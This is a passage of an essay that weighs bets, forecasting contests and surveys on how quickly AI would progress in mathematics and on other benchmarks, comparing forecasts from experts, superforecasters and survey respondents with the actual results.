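After AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, the bettor wrote that winning seemed very likely. The gold-level results a year later appear to meet the terms, even if "by 2026" means before January 2026.

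### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven conditions

In April 2022 a forum post put the chance above 30% that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two AI researchers thought that this was a strong overstatement. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of the following would happen by a set date:

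1. AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge.
2. A company trains a single model with more than 10^30 calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
3. AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator or the ability to run code.
4. AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem.
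5. AI wins olympiad gold, under Christiano's criteria but without the open-source rule.
6. A robot washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking any.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two of the seven conditions are mathematical, so progress in mathematics alone could decide the bet. Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, so the break-even probability was 50%. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, a taker had to risk $3,000 to win $1,000, so the break-even probability was 75%.

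A person could take either bet without thinking any particular condition was likely. If the conditions are independent and each has probability q, the chance that at least two come true is 1 − (1 − q)^7 − 7q(1 − q)^6. This equals 50% when q is about 23%, and 75% when q is about 34%. These figures are only rough because the conditions are in fact linked.

Some readers objected that the bet did not contradict the post that prompted it, because a person who sees a 30% chance of imminent danger need not see a 75% chance of two of these events. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the bet's conditions fell well short of human-level AI, so anyone who thought it might be close should give them a much higher chance than 30%.

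Two people accepted the bet. One took the 2030 version and risked $1,500 against $500. Another reader, who worked with robots, declined to bet money but predicted that AI would meet neither mathematical condition by 2026 or even by 2030. This reader wrote that MATH would need significant improvements in algorithms.

Barnett announced in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, two years before the earlier deadline. Neither man named the deciding conditions in the short notices they added to the offer. The mathematical conditions cannot have been decisive, because AI had met neither when the men conceded. The best score on MATH was still 87.8% in April 2024, and olympiad gold came in July 2025, before the 2026 deadline but long after the bet had effectively ended. Both men were judging where the trend would lead.

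Barnett later reviewed each condition and called the bet a really bad one to make, even for someone who expected slow AI progress. On MMLU, for instance, random guessing scores 25%, and the trend already pointed to more than 90% within a few years. He was surprised that more people had not taken the bet, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have noticed how poor the predictions were.

### Litt and Besiroglu on research papers

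In March 2025 Besiroglu bet Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt had started a social media thread mocking exaggerated claims about AI. He would owe $750 if he lost, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, so Besiroglu's break-even probability was 250/1,000, or 25%.

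*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) set out the terms. The papers had to be in number theory and as good as those the *Annals* was publishing in 2025. The AI had to work without detailed mathematical guidance and could use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would decide whether it had succeeded.

Litt said the $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs for a top mathematician to produce such a paper. He wanted to know whether AI could do research better than the best mathematicians, so a single lucky paper would not normally be enough, although an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann Hypothesis would be. He intended to favour Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear, for example if AI could write great papers in only some parts of number theory.

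The standard was high. One commenter estimated that the journal publishes around 40 papers a year, so a system that met the terms could match its yearly output for about $4 million. The commenter thought such a system would also imply explosive progress in AI research. Litt thought AI would quite likely be involved in a paper of this quality by 2030, but was unlikely to produce one alone.

Litt's view changed over the next 18 months. In an interview with Epoch AI, *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he compared the hardest problems AI could then solve to problems that take a strong student a couple of hours. He expected high-quality research only once AI could complete tasks that take people six months. But he expected AI to settle some "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning published ones that someone had cared about and spent at least a few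 hours on.

AI then did better than Litt expected on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. AI appeared to have at least partly solved as many as eight of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. By February 2026 Litt had written "I now expect to lose this bet", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He admitted he had misjudged even the models that already existed.

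Litt conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results. The *Annals* had not accepted any paper written by AI, and Litt said AI had not yet met the terms, although he expected it to very soon. He had expected AI to need more of the skills that human mathematicians use.

The later results do not clearly settle the original question. The Riemann Hypothesis belongs to number theory, but Alpöge chose the proof's approach, so Claude did not work autonomously. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis may be a better candidate, since most results in that release came from a single prompt. Someone would still have to judge the papers' quality and whether AI could produce more of them within the budget.

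Litt's concession is better evidence of his beliefs than of the milestone's date. If AI meets the terms by March 2030, his surprise will be more than 2 bits, assuming his original probability was below 25%. His opinion carries unusual weight because he was also the bet's judge, and he gave up $750 when he could have waited more than three years.

### Predictions without stakes

Mathematicians have also made public predictions without betting on them. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in late 2024, Terence Tao expected its problems to resist AI for several years at least. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added after the launch. Tao underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but nobody can calculate his surprise in bits because "several years" is imprecise and he gave no probability.

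He also made a prediction about the Riemann Hypothesis, but press accounts of it differ. According to The New Indian Express, he thought in October 2026 that a solution could not be expected before 2050 and would take people working with a new kind of AI and new mathematics. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reported instead that he thought people and AI might be able to prove it by 2050. Understanding AI described his remark as speculation that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

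The first version was wrong by 24 years. The second is compatible with a proof in 2026, although Tao presumably didn't expect one within weeks. If 2050 was his median date, how much the proof surprised him depends on how much probability he gave to the very near future, which he did not say. Alpöge's timeline of his work also begins in October, so the successful attempt started around the time of Tao's remark. Tao correctly predicted that people and AI would find the proof together.

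After the 2025 olympiad, Litt also asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some or all of the obstacles to AI research might soon disappear, or might already have disappeared. The proof came about 16 months later. Litt's answer could still have been right, because a proof can arrive soon without having been clearly foreseeable.

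### Predictions that were too fast

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. It is the best-known failed prediction about AI and mathematics, and it was too optimistic. Two years earlier, the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw, had proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work that tried to derive mathematics from logic. Those theorems were already known, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the program as stepping through existing logic without inventing new mathematics.

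In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. No computer had done so by 1968. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, but people designed the argument and the computer checked a large number of cases. If OpenAI's unit distance result of May 2026 is the first to count, the prediction came true 58 years late. An earlier result might count under a looser definition of "important" or if a smaller role for the computer is enough.

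A more recent forecast also seems to have expected progress too soon, though by much less. The former juror who commented on Christiano's bet gave a chance of over 50% that by 2024 AI would be able to solve combinatorics problems from the two easiest positions on an olympiad paper. In July 2025, no publicly available model could solve the combinatorics problem about lines, the easiest on that year's paper. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because a single problem may be unusually hard for AI and the companies' unreleased models did solve it.

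Some mathematical forecasts have been fairly accurate. Litt told Epoch AI that computational number theorists sometimes extrapolate the growth of computing power to predict the year someone will solve a problem. This works when they already know a method and lack only the computing power to carry it out. It is much harder to predict when a person or an AI will have a new idea.

### What wagers can show

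People bet when they disagree, so wagers provide little evidence of errors that everyone shares. If every forecaster had given olympiad gold a 5% chance, nobody would have had a reason to bet on it, and a gold would have surprised everyone without producing a winner. Even people who disagree deeply may have trouble finding a suitable question. Christiano and Yudkowsky searched for a claim that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk more credit, but found none that would resolve in time. They bet on olympiad gold because they disagreed about it and could check the result, though Christiano admitted that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

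The terms are also a compromise, and small changes to them can change the outcome. Litt's bet covered only number theory, where he considered AI weaker than in optimisation or proving inequalities. A bet about all of mathematics would have been easier for Besiroglu to win. The seven-condition offer combined mathematics with robots and cars, so a loss for Barnett and Besiroglu does not show which of their forecasts was wrong.

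The odds may not reflect beliefs accurately either. People who expect an AI catastrophe have little use for money that arrives after it. In another bet, Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan dealt with this by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky must repay him with winnings if the world survives to 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet had no such upfront payment, and its taker could gain at most a third of the amount at risk over nearly eight years. A critic noted that an index fund would probably do better. The taker replied that the bet was meant to show that the beliefs were serious, and that the money mattered little.

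Counting only settled bets also favours people who expect fast progress. A sceptic who bets that AI will not do something by 2030 can lose at any time but cannot win before 2030 unless the other side concedes. If 100 such bets were made in 2025, each on an event with a 25% chance of happening by 2030, about 25 of the events would happen, perhaps ten of them by the end of 2026. The record would then show ten defeats for sceptics and no victories, even if the sceptics had estimated every probability correctly.

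The four bets against sceptics also provide fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. The same olympiad result decided the bets with Christiano and Vassar. Besiroglu took part in two bets; he lost one by underestimating AI and won the other after becoming more optimistic.

People hear about bets and predictions because of how they ended. Litt's concession led to an interview about a bet of a few hundred dollars, and Simon and Newell's prediction is famous because it failed. Nobody has collected the similar bets and predictions that ended without attracting attention. Choosing examples afterwards is especially misleading in mathematics because there are thousands of open problems. AI will solve some of them sooner than expected, and people will discuss those.

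After the Riemann Hypothesis was proved, Yudkowsky wrote that it was the mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, in a comment quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He argued that with earlier results, one could still ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann Hypothesis is less open to this objection because mathematicians had singled it out long before anyone knew whether it would be easy for AI.

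## Scored forecasting contests

Scored contests avoid some of the weaknesses of wagers. All participants answer the same questions, whether or not they disagree, and the organisers choose the questions before they know the outcomes. Two such contests, which began in 2021 and 2022, covered mathematics and other subjects. In both, forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but also its progress on a test of general academic knowledge.

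### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks, including MATH, which the group had recently released. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later years.

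Besides MATH and the academic knowledge test MMLU, the contest included two vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing with objects in short video clips. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small pictures that someone has altered slightly to mislead it, an ability researchers call robustness.

| Benchmark | Ability | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
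|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Robustness | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score stood at 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, and it rose by about 43. Steinhardt (2022) called this progress "much faster than predicted" in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk to mathematical AI researchers. Robustness was the only ability that improved more slowly than forecasters expected.

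The forecasters had also assigned probabilities across the range of possible scores on each benchmark. They had given almost no probability to scores as high as the actual MATH and MMLU results. The two vision results were less surprising. The MATH result exceeded its central forecast by far more points than the MMLU result did, but points on different tests are hard to compare.

The contest forecasters' longer-range forecast for MATH was also much too low. They gave a median of 52% for June 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Steinhardt was surprised at the time that they expected so much progress, but AI came within two points of that median three years early. Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users to forecast the best MATH score before 2025. That question resolved at 94.8%, far above the contest's range, six months before the contest's forecast date.

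The first-year error was large only because Google happened to release Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day of the first deadline. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and the large error would have appeared in the second year instead. A yearly deadline can therefore make one year's forecasts look much better or worse than they were, although the error in the 2025 forecast does not depend on a single day.

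### Were the forecasters to blame?

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. One possible excuse was Hypermind's software, which limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, had complained about the limit while making his MMLU forecast. He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without the limit.

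He wrote that even without the limit, there was a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Using software without such limits, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%. AI reached that score in 2022, four years earlier. Neither software limits nor a lack of effort by Hypermind's forecasters can explain this second error.

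Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He thought he expected faster progress than they did, and even he had found the contest's forecasts for MATH aggressive. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI models could do. But nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts beforehand, so his view was only an impression, and the next round of results gave him reason to revise it.

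### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and his reasoning. He later compared them with forecasts Metaculus users had made by the same date and with Hypermind's forecasts, which closed four weeks later.

The best MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score no higher than that. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. He had slightly overestimated progress in mathematics and slightly underestimated it in general knowledge, but neither result was surprising. Metaculus users expected slightly faster progress on both tests, and Steinhardt judged their forecasts marginally better than his own.

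A year after Minerva, Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH. Their range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. The largest error was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because he calculated that combining two existing methods would already score 74.2%.

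By then, some forecasters had begun to expect too much progress in mathematics. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the last median forecast before the June 2023 result was 76.3%, and users gave only a one-in-four chance to a score below 70.7%. The actual score was 69.6%. The error was small, but in the opposite direction from the previous year's.

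The result also depended on the rules, which excluded systems that used a calculator or ran code, because a simple program can solve some contest problems by trying every possible answer. In August 2023 researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% when it could run code. If the rules had allowed this and the deadline had been slightly later, a forecast of 76% would have been too low. The paper that reported the official 69.6% record also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that system had trained on data the rules did not allow.

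Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had correctly named most of the ways MATH scores would improve, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data, and that a new system might lack some of the specialised training that helped Minerva. He rated his reasoning "good but not great".

Steinhardt also wanted to include the participants in a larger 2022 tournament, but their forecasts were for 2024 scores, not 2023 scores. He therefore used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024 in place of the result. If a group's 95th percentile is well chosen, the result should exceed it only 5% of the time.

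Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the 95th percentiles of the tournament's AI experts, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. They gave a 7% chance that the MATH score would exceed Steinhardt's own 95th percentile. Both tournament groups had probably underestimated the chance of rapid progress, the superforecasters more so than the experts.

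This led Steinhardt to think that experts could forecast fairly well when they wrote down probabilities and had a small incentive to be accurate. His earlier impression of them had come mostly from hallway conversations. Experts willing to enter a forecasting tournament may also be better at forecasting than their colleagues.

### The 2022 tournament

The larger contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines ranging from a few years away to the end of the century.

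Participants made forecasts, discussed them and revised them over four stages. The format was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Teams competed for money, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The experts and superforecasters still disagreed on most of the major risks.

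The timing gave participants a chance to learn from Steinhardt's first results. In the opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, less than five points above Minerva's recent score. Many had apparently not heard of Minerva or had not had time to revise their forecasts. In a later stage, one participant cited the gap between the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts, but not by enough.

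By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities reported by the Forecasting Research Institute for four AI achievements and converts each to bits of surprise. QuALITY tests how well a system understands long passages of text.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Surprise | Domain experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
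| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |

For the three benchmarks, each percentage is presumably the chance that AI would score at least as high as it did, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. For the olympiad, participants forecast the year of the first gold, and these low probabilities mean that both groups' median dates were after July 2025.

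Superforecasters were 0.4 bits more surprised by the MMLU result than by the MATH result, while experts were 0.2 bits more surprised by MATH than by MMLU. These gaps are too small to show that either group was worse at predicting mathematics than general knowledge. The case that mathematics was harder to predict therefore depends on the olympiad.

The experts outscored the superforecasters on all four achievements, by margins ranging from 1.1 bits on QuALITY to 1.9 bits on gold. On average, the experts gave a 24.6% probability to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. But the expert figures may reflect the views of only a few people. Only five domain experts answered another of the tournament's AI questions, on whether human-level AI would exist by 2030, compared with around 30 superforecasters.

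Discussion between the groups may not always have helped. The experts initially gave much higher forecasts than the superforecasters for how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2030, then lowered them after the two groups talked. One reader of the results thought the experts' first forecasts already looked too low and the revised ones looked much worse. The question has not yet resolved.

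### Why the olympiad result may exaggerate the difference

Like bets against sceptics, the olympiad question can resolve early only if AI succeeds, so it favours surprises. The benchmark questions do not have this bias, because a question about a score in 2024 resolves in 2024 whether progress is fast or slow.

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted, for example, when a book written by AI would become a *New York Times* bestseller. If no such book appears for many years, that question will stay open and will not count against anyone's forecast during that time.

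This makes it risky to compare gold with the three benchmarks and conclude that olympiad mathematics advanced unusually fast, although the 2.3% is no less surprising for that question. If the 2025 paper had been harder and AI had missed gold, the question would have stayed open that summer. MATH would then have been the only mathematical achievement of the four, and the superforecasters would have appeared slightly better at predicting mathematics than general knowledge.

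### Climate technology and simple rules

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to become much cheaper by 2024, with median forecasts of $4.50 per kilogram from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the domain experts, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Both groups made a much larger error about machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was that these would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The machines actually captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high.

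On these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so a general habit of underestimating technology cannot explain both sets of errors. The experts' better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as well as knowledge of it.

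Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which is about third from the bottom in a group of 100.

Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending current trends.

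The two rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. AI benchmark scores changed quickly. A forecaster who assumed no change after Minerva would have predicted about 50% on MATH for 2024, but the Metaculus question on the best score before 2025 resolved at 94.8%. The no-change rule scored well overall because of questions on other subjects.

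Extending the trend would also have been hard for MATH. The trend was almost flat until Minerva raised the score from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. A straight line through those two points would have reached 100% by about the summer of 2023, when the actual score was 69.6%. The good overall record of trend extrapolation does not show that it would have predicted AI's progress in mathematics.

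The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about humanity's long-term future deserve more trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so the short-term results gave no clear reason to favor the views of either the more worried or the less worried participants.

### What four AI questions can establish

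All four AI achievements showed faster progress than forecasters expected. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the four questions were. If the superforecasters' probabilities were well calibrated, each question had a 20.1% chance of showing progress at least as surprisingly fast as the result on QuALITY, the least surprising of the four.

If the questions were independent, the chance that all four results would be at least that surprising would be 0.201 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 600. The results would then be strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress. At the other extreme, faster progress in language models might have pushed all four results up together, so that one surprise guaranteed the other three. The chance would then be about 1 in 5, and the results would be weak evidence.

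The same calculation for the domain experts gives a chance of about 1 in 28 if the questions were independent and 43.5% if the results always moved together. For both groups, the true figure lies between the two extremes, probably well away from the one for full independence, because general language models improved on all of these tasks in the same few years. The evidence against the superforecasters' predictions is therefore stronger than the evidence against the experts', but both are weaker than four independent surprises would be.

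The Hypermind results add support, since different people made a similar error about MATH and MMLU a year earlier. But they are not fully independent evidence, because the two contests shared two benchmarks and at least one participant. That participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. A contest that excludes such knowledge measures how well people forecast from public information, which may lag behind what AI companies know.

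However, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analyzed a broader set of questions from Metaculus tournaments about AI progress and found no evidence of bias in either direction. For each question, it looked at where the result fell within the users' final forecast. The results were spread about evenly from the bottom to the top of the forecast ranges. They would have clustered near the top if users had generally expected too little progress.

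That finding is compatible with the results of the other contests. It uses forecasts from when each question closed, and by then users had seen more of the relevant progress than someone forecasting years ahead. The test may also have missed a small bias. Still, the finding shows that forecasters have not underestimated AI on every kind of question, and that four well-known surprises are a poor guide to how well they forecast in general.

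None of the four achievements involved an agentic or dangerous skill, so they cannot show whether forecasters were more wrong about mathematics than about such skills. The tournament's clearest comparison is between MATH and MMLU, two written tests on which language models improved at the same time.

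## Surveys that asked the same people about several skills

AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, asked the same people, over the same few weeks, to forecast the best AI scores by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks of mathematical, agentic and dangerous skills. Their mathematics forecast was almost exactly right, while cybersecurity improved much faster than they expected. But the mathematics forecast combines answers given before and after an announcement by OpenAI, and the two sets of answers were far off in opposite directions.

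### The 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. After filtering, the survey had 421 respondents, 413 of whom appear on the final leaderboard. All questions were optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter, so they do not represent AI experts in general. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these views are unlikely to underestimate AI out of general scepticism.

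| Benchmark | Skill | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |

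FrontierMath here means the original problems, without the research-level Tier 4. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional contests in which teams look for weaknesses in programs. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and about 25 hours on the hardest. OSWorld has simple office tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and computer science students completed 72.4% of them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs in Python software. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, on which the supplied code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1.

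The last column is each score's actual gain divided by the gain respondents expected. On Cybench, for example, they expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47, so the ratio is 1.7. By this measure, respondents underestimated progress in cybersecurity the most, followed by computer use, and overestimated progress in software repair.

To find the cause of the Cybench error, Epoch AI read explanations written by a few dozen respondents. Some had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its past scores. Many others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of strong hacking ability would bring more scrutiny. A respondent could therefore have judged AI's hacking ability correctly but still forecast too low a score by misjudging what companies would publish.

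### Before and after o3

Around 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a reasoning model, o3. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark less than two months old on which the previous best score was 2%.

Epoch AI gives separate results for forecasts made before and after the announcement. The earlier median was about 30 points below the eventual result, or roughly 11%, a figure o3 had passed by the end of 2024, before the forecast year began. The later median was about 10 points too high, or roughly 51%.

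On the leaderboard, 138 people forecast before o3 and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The earlier group expected a gain of about 9 points from 2%, and the actual gain was 38.7, a ratio of more than 4. The later group expected a gain of about 27 points from 24%, and the actual gain was 16.7, a ratio of about 0.6. The combined median fell between the two groups' medians and was, by chance, within a point of the result.

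Mathematics was therefore probably the most underestimated skill in the survey among people who had not seen o3's score. Their forecasts for the other benchmarks were probably also below the combined medians, since Binksmith and colleagues found that later forecasts were generally more optimistic about AI. But Cybench's ratio would match FrontierMath's only if the earlier group's median had been about 46%, rather than the combined 62%. A gap that large is unlikely, because o3 still had no public Cybench score in May 2025.

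The error may have had more to do with the benchmark being new than with its subject being mathematics. In early December 2024 forecasters had no trend to extrapolate, and a score of 2% is weak evidence of how close AI models are to solving the other problems, because a near miss scores the same as a failure to begin. Scores on the MATH benchmark had also started low before Minerva's result surprised the forecasters of 2021.

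Forecasts on prediction markets changed just as sharply. In the first version of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the highest answer covered all scores from 30% to 100%. After o3, that range was too wide to be useful, so Manifold opened another market with narrower ranges. In a snapshot of the new market, traders gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more and only 12% to the range that contained the actual result. The market had few traders, but they made the same error as the later survey respondents.

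Epoch AI's analyst made it too, and in May 2025 expected a score clearly above 50% by December and considered even 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level work might have seemed likely to solve about three-quarters of the test. The analyst later concluded that these levels did not separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

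The 24% starting point may also have been too high. It came from OpenAI's own test, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Using that score instead raises the later group's ratio only to about 0.7. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and could see all the problems and solutions except for a set of 50.

### Problems with the other scores

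Binksmith and colleagues gave survey respondents an outdated starting score for Cybench. They listed the best score as 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1.

The effect of this error depends on what respondents would have forecast if they had been given the right figure, 45%. If they had still expected a gain of 27 points, their forecast would have been 72% and the ratio would fall to 37/27, or 1.4, the same as for computer use. If they had kept their forecast of 62%, the ratio would rise to 37/17, or 2.2. In both cases they would have underestimated cybersecurity.

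The final Cybench score also covers 39 of the 40 tasks, because Anthropic did not reproduce the other one. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39. Counting the missing task as a failure would have lowered the score only to 80%.

OSWorld changed more. Its developers revised most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the instructions after that. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live information from the web, so the starting and final scores come from somewhat different tests. A model can complete many of the tasks without using the graphical interface, but some respondents had been cautious because the tasks seemed to require interpreting images of the screen.

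On SWE-bench Verified, the starting score of 55% was also soon too low. The score rose to 62% in December 2024, and OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's score because the model had five attempts at each problem. A programmer fixing real software cannot use hidden tests to choose the best of five versions.

Scores on the software repair benchmark may have fallen short of the forecasts because the benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI doubted this, since earlier analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored about 84%, less than the median forecast of 88%. This makes the ratio of 0.8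 weak evidence that AI's ability to repair software grew more slowly than expected.

The RE-Bench result has a different weakness. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tested. The estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks average 1.82. Some respondents forecast higher scores, probably because they had not considered that there was a limit.

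### Comparing benchmarks with different scales

Ten points may be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another. Gains also tend to shrink near the top, where only the hardest or faulty problems remain. Comparing odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed, is one way to allow for this. In the Cybench forecast, these odds rise from 0.54 to 1.63, roughly a tripling. They actually rose to 4.56, more than an eightfold increase.

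The logarithms of these multiples can be compared in the same way as gains in points. On this scale, the ratio of actual to forecast gain is 1.9 for cybersecurity, 1.4 for computer use, 1.0 for mathematics and 0.7 for software repair, the same order as before. RE-Bench scores cannot be converted to odds in this way because they are not percentages of tasks solved.

Another method uses the respondents' own uncertainty. With each forecast, they could give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Well-calibrated intervals would contain about 80% of the results.

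| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |

By this measure, mathematics is closer to cybersecurity than to the other skills. The median mathematics forecast was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the intervals missed the result. Respondents' intervals for Cybench also missed more often than their stated confidence implied. These shares are imprecise measures of forecasting skill. Everyone forecast the same five results, so one unusual result can make many intervals miss at once. Also, fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval.

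### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. In 2023 the company had adopted a framework that rates risk in four areas on a four-level scale from low to critical. The ratings describe a model's risk before OpenAI adds safeguards.

| Area | Rise by the end of 2025 | Median probability | Outcome | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
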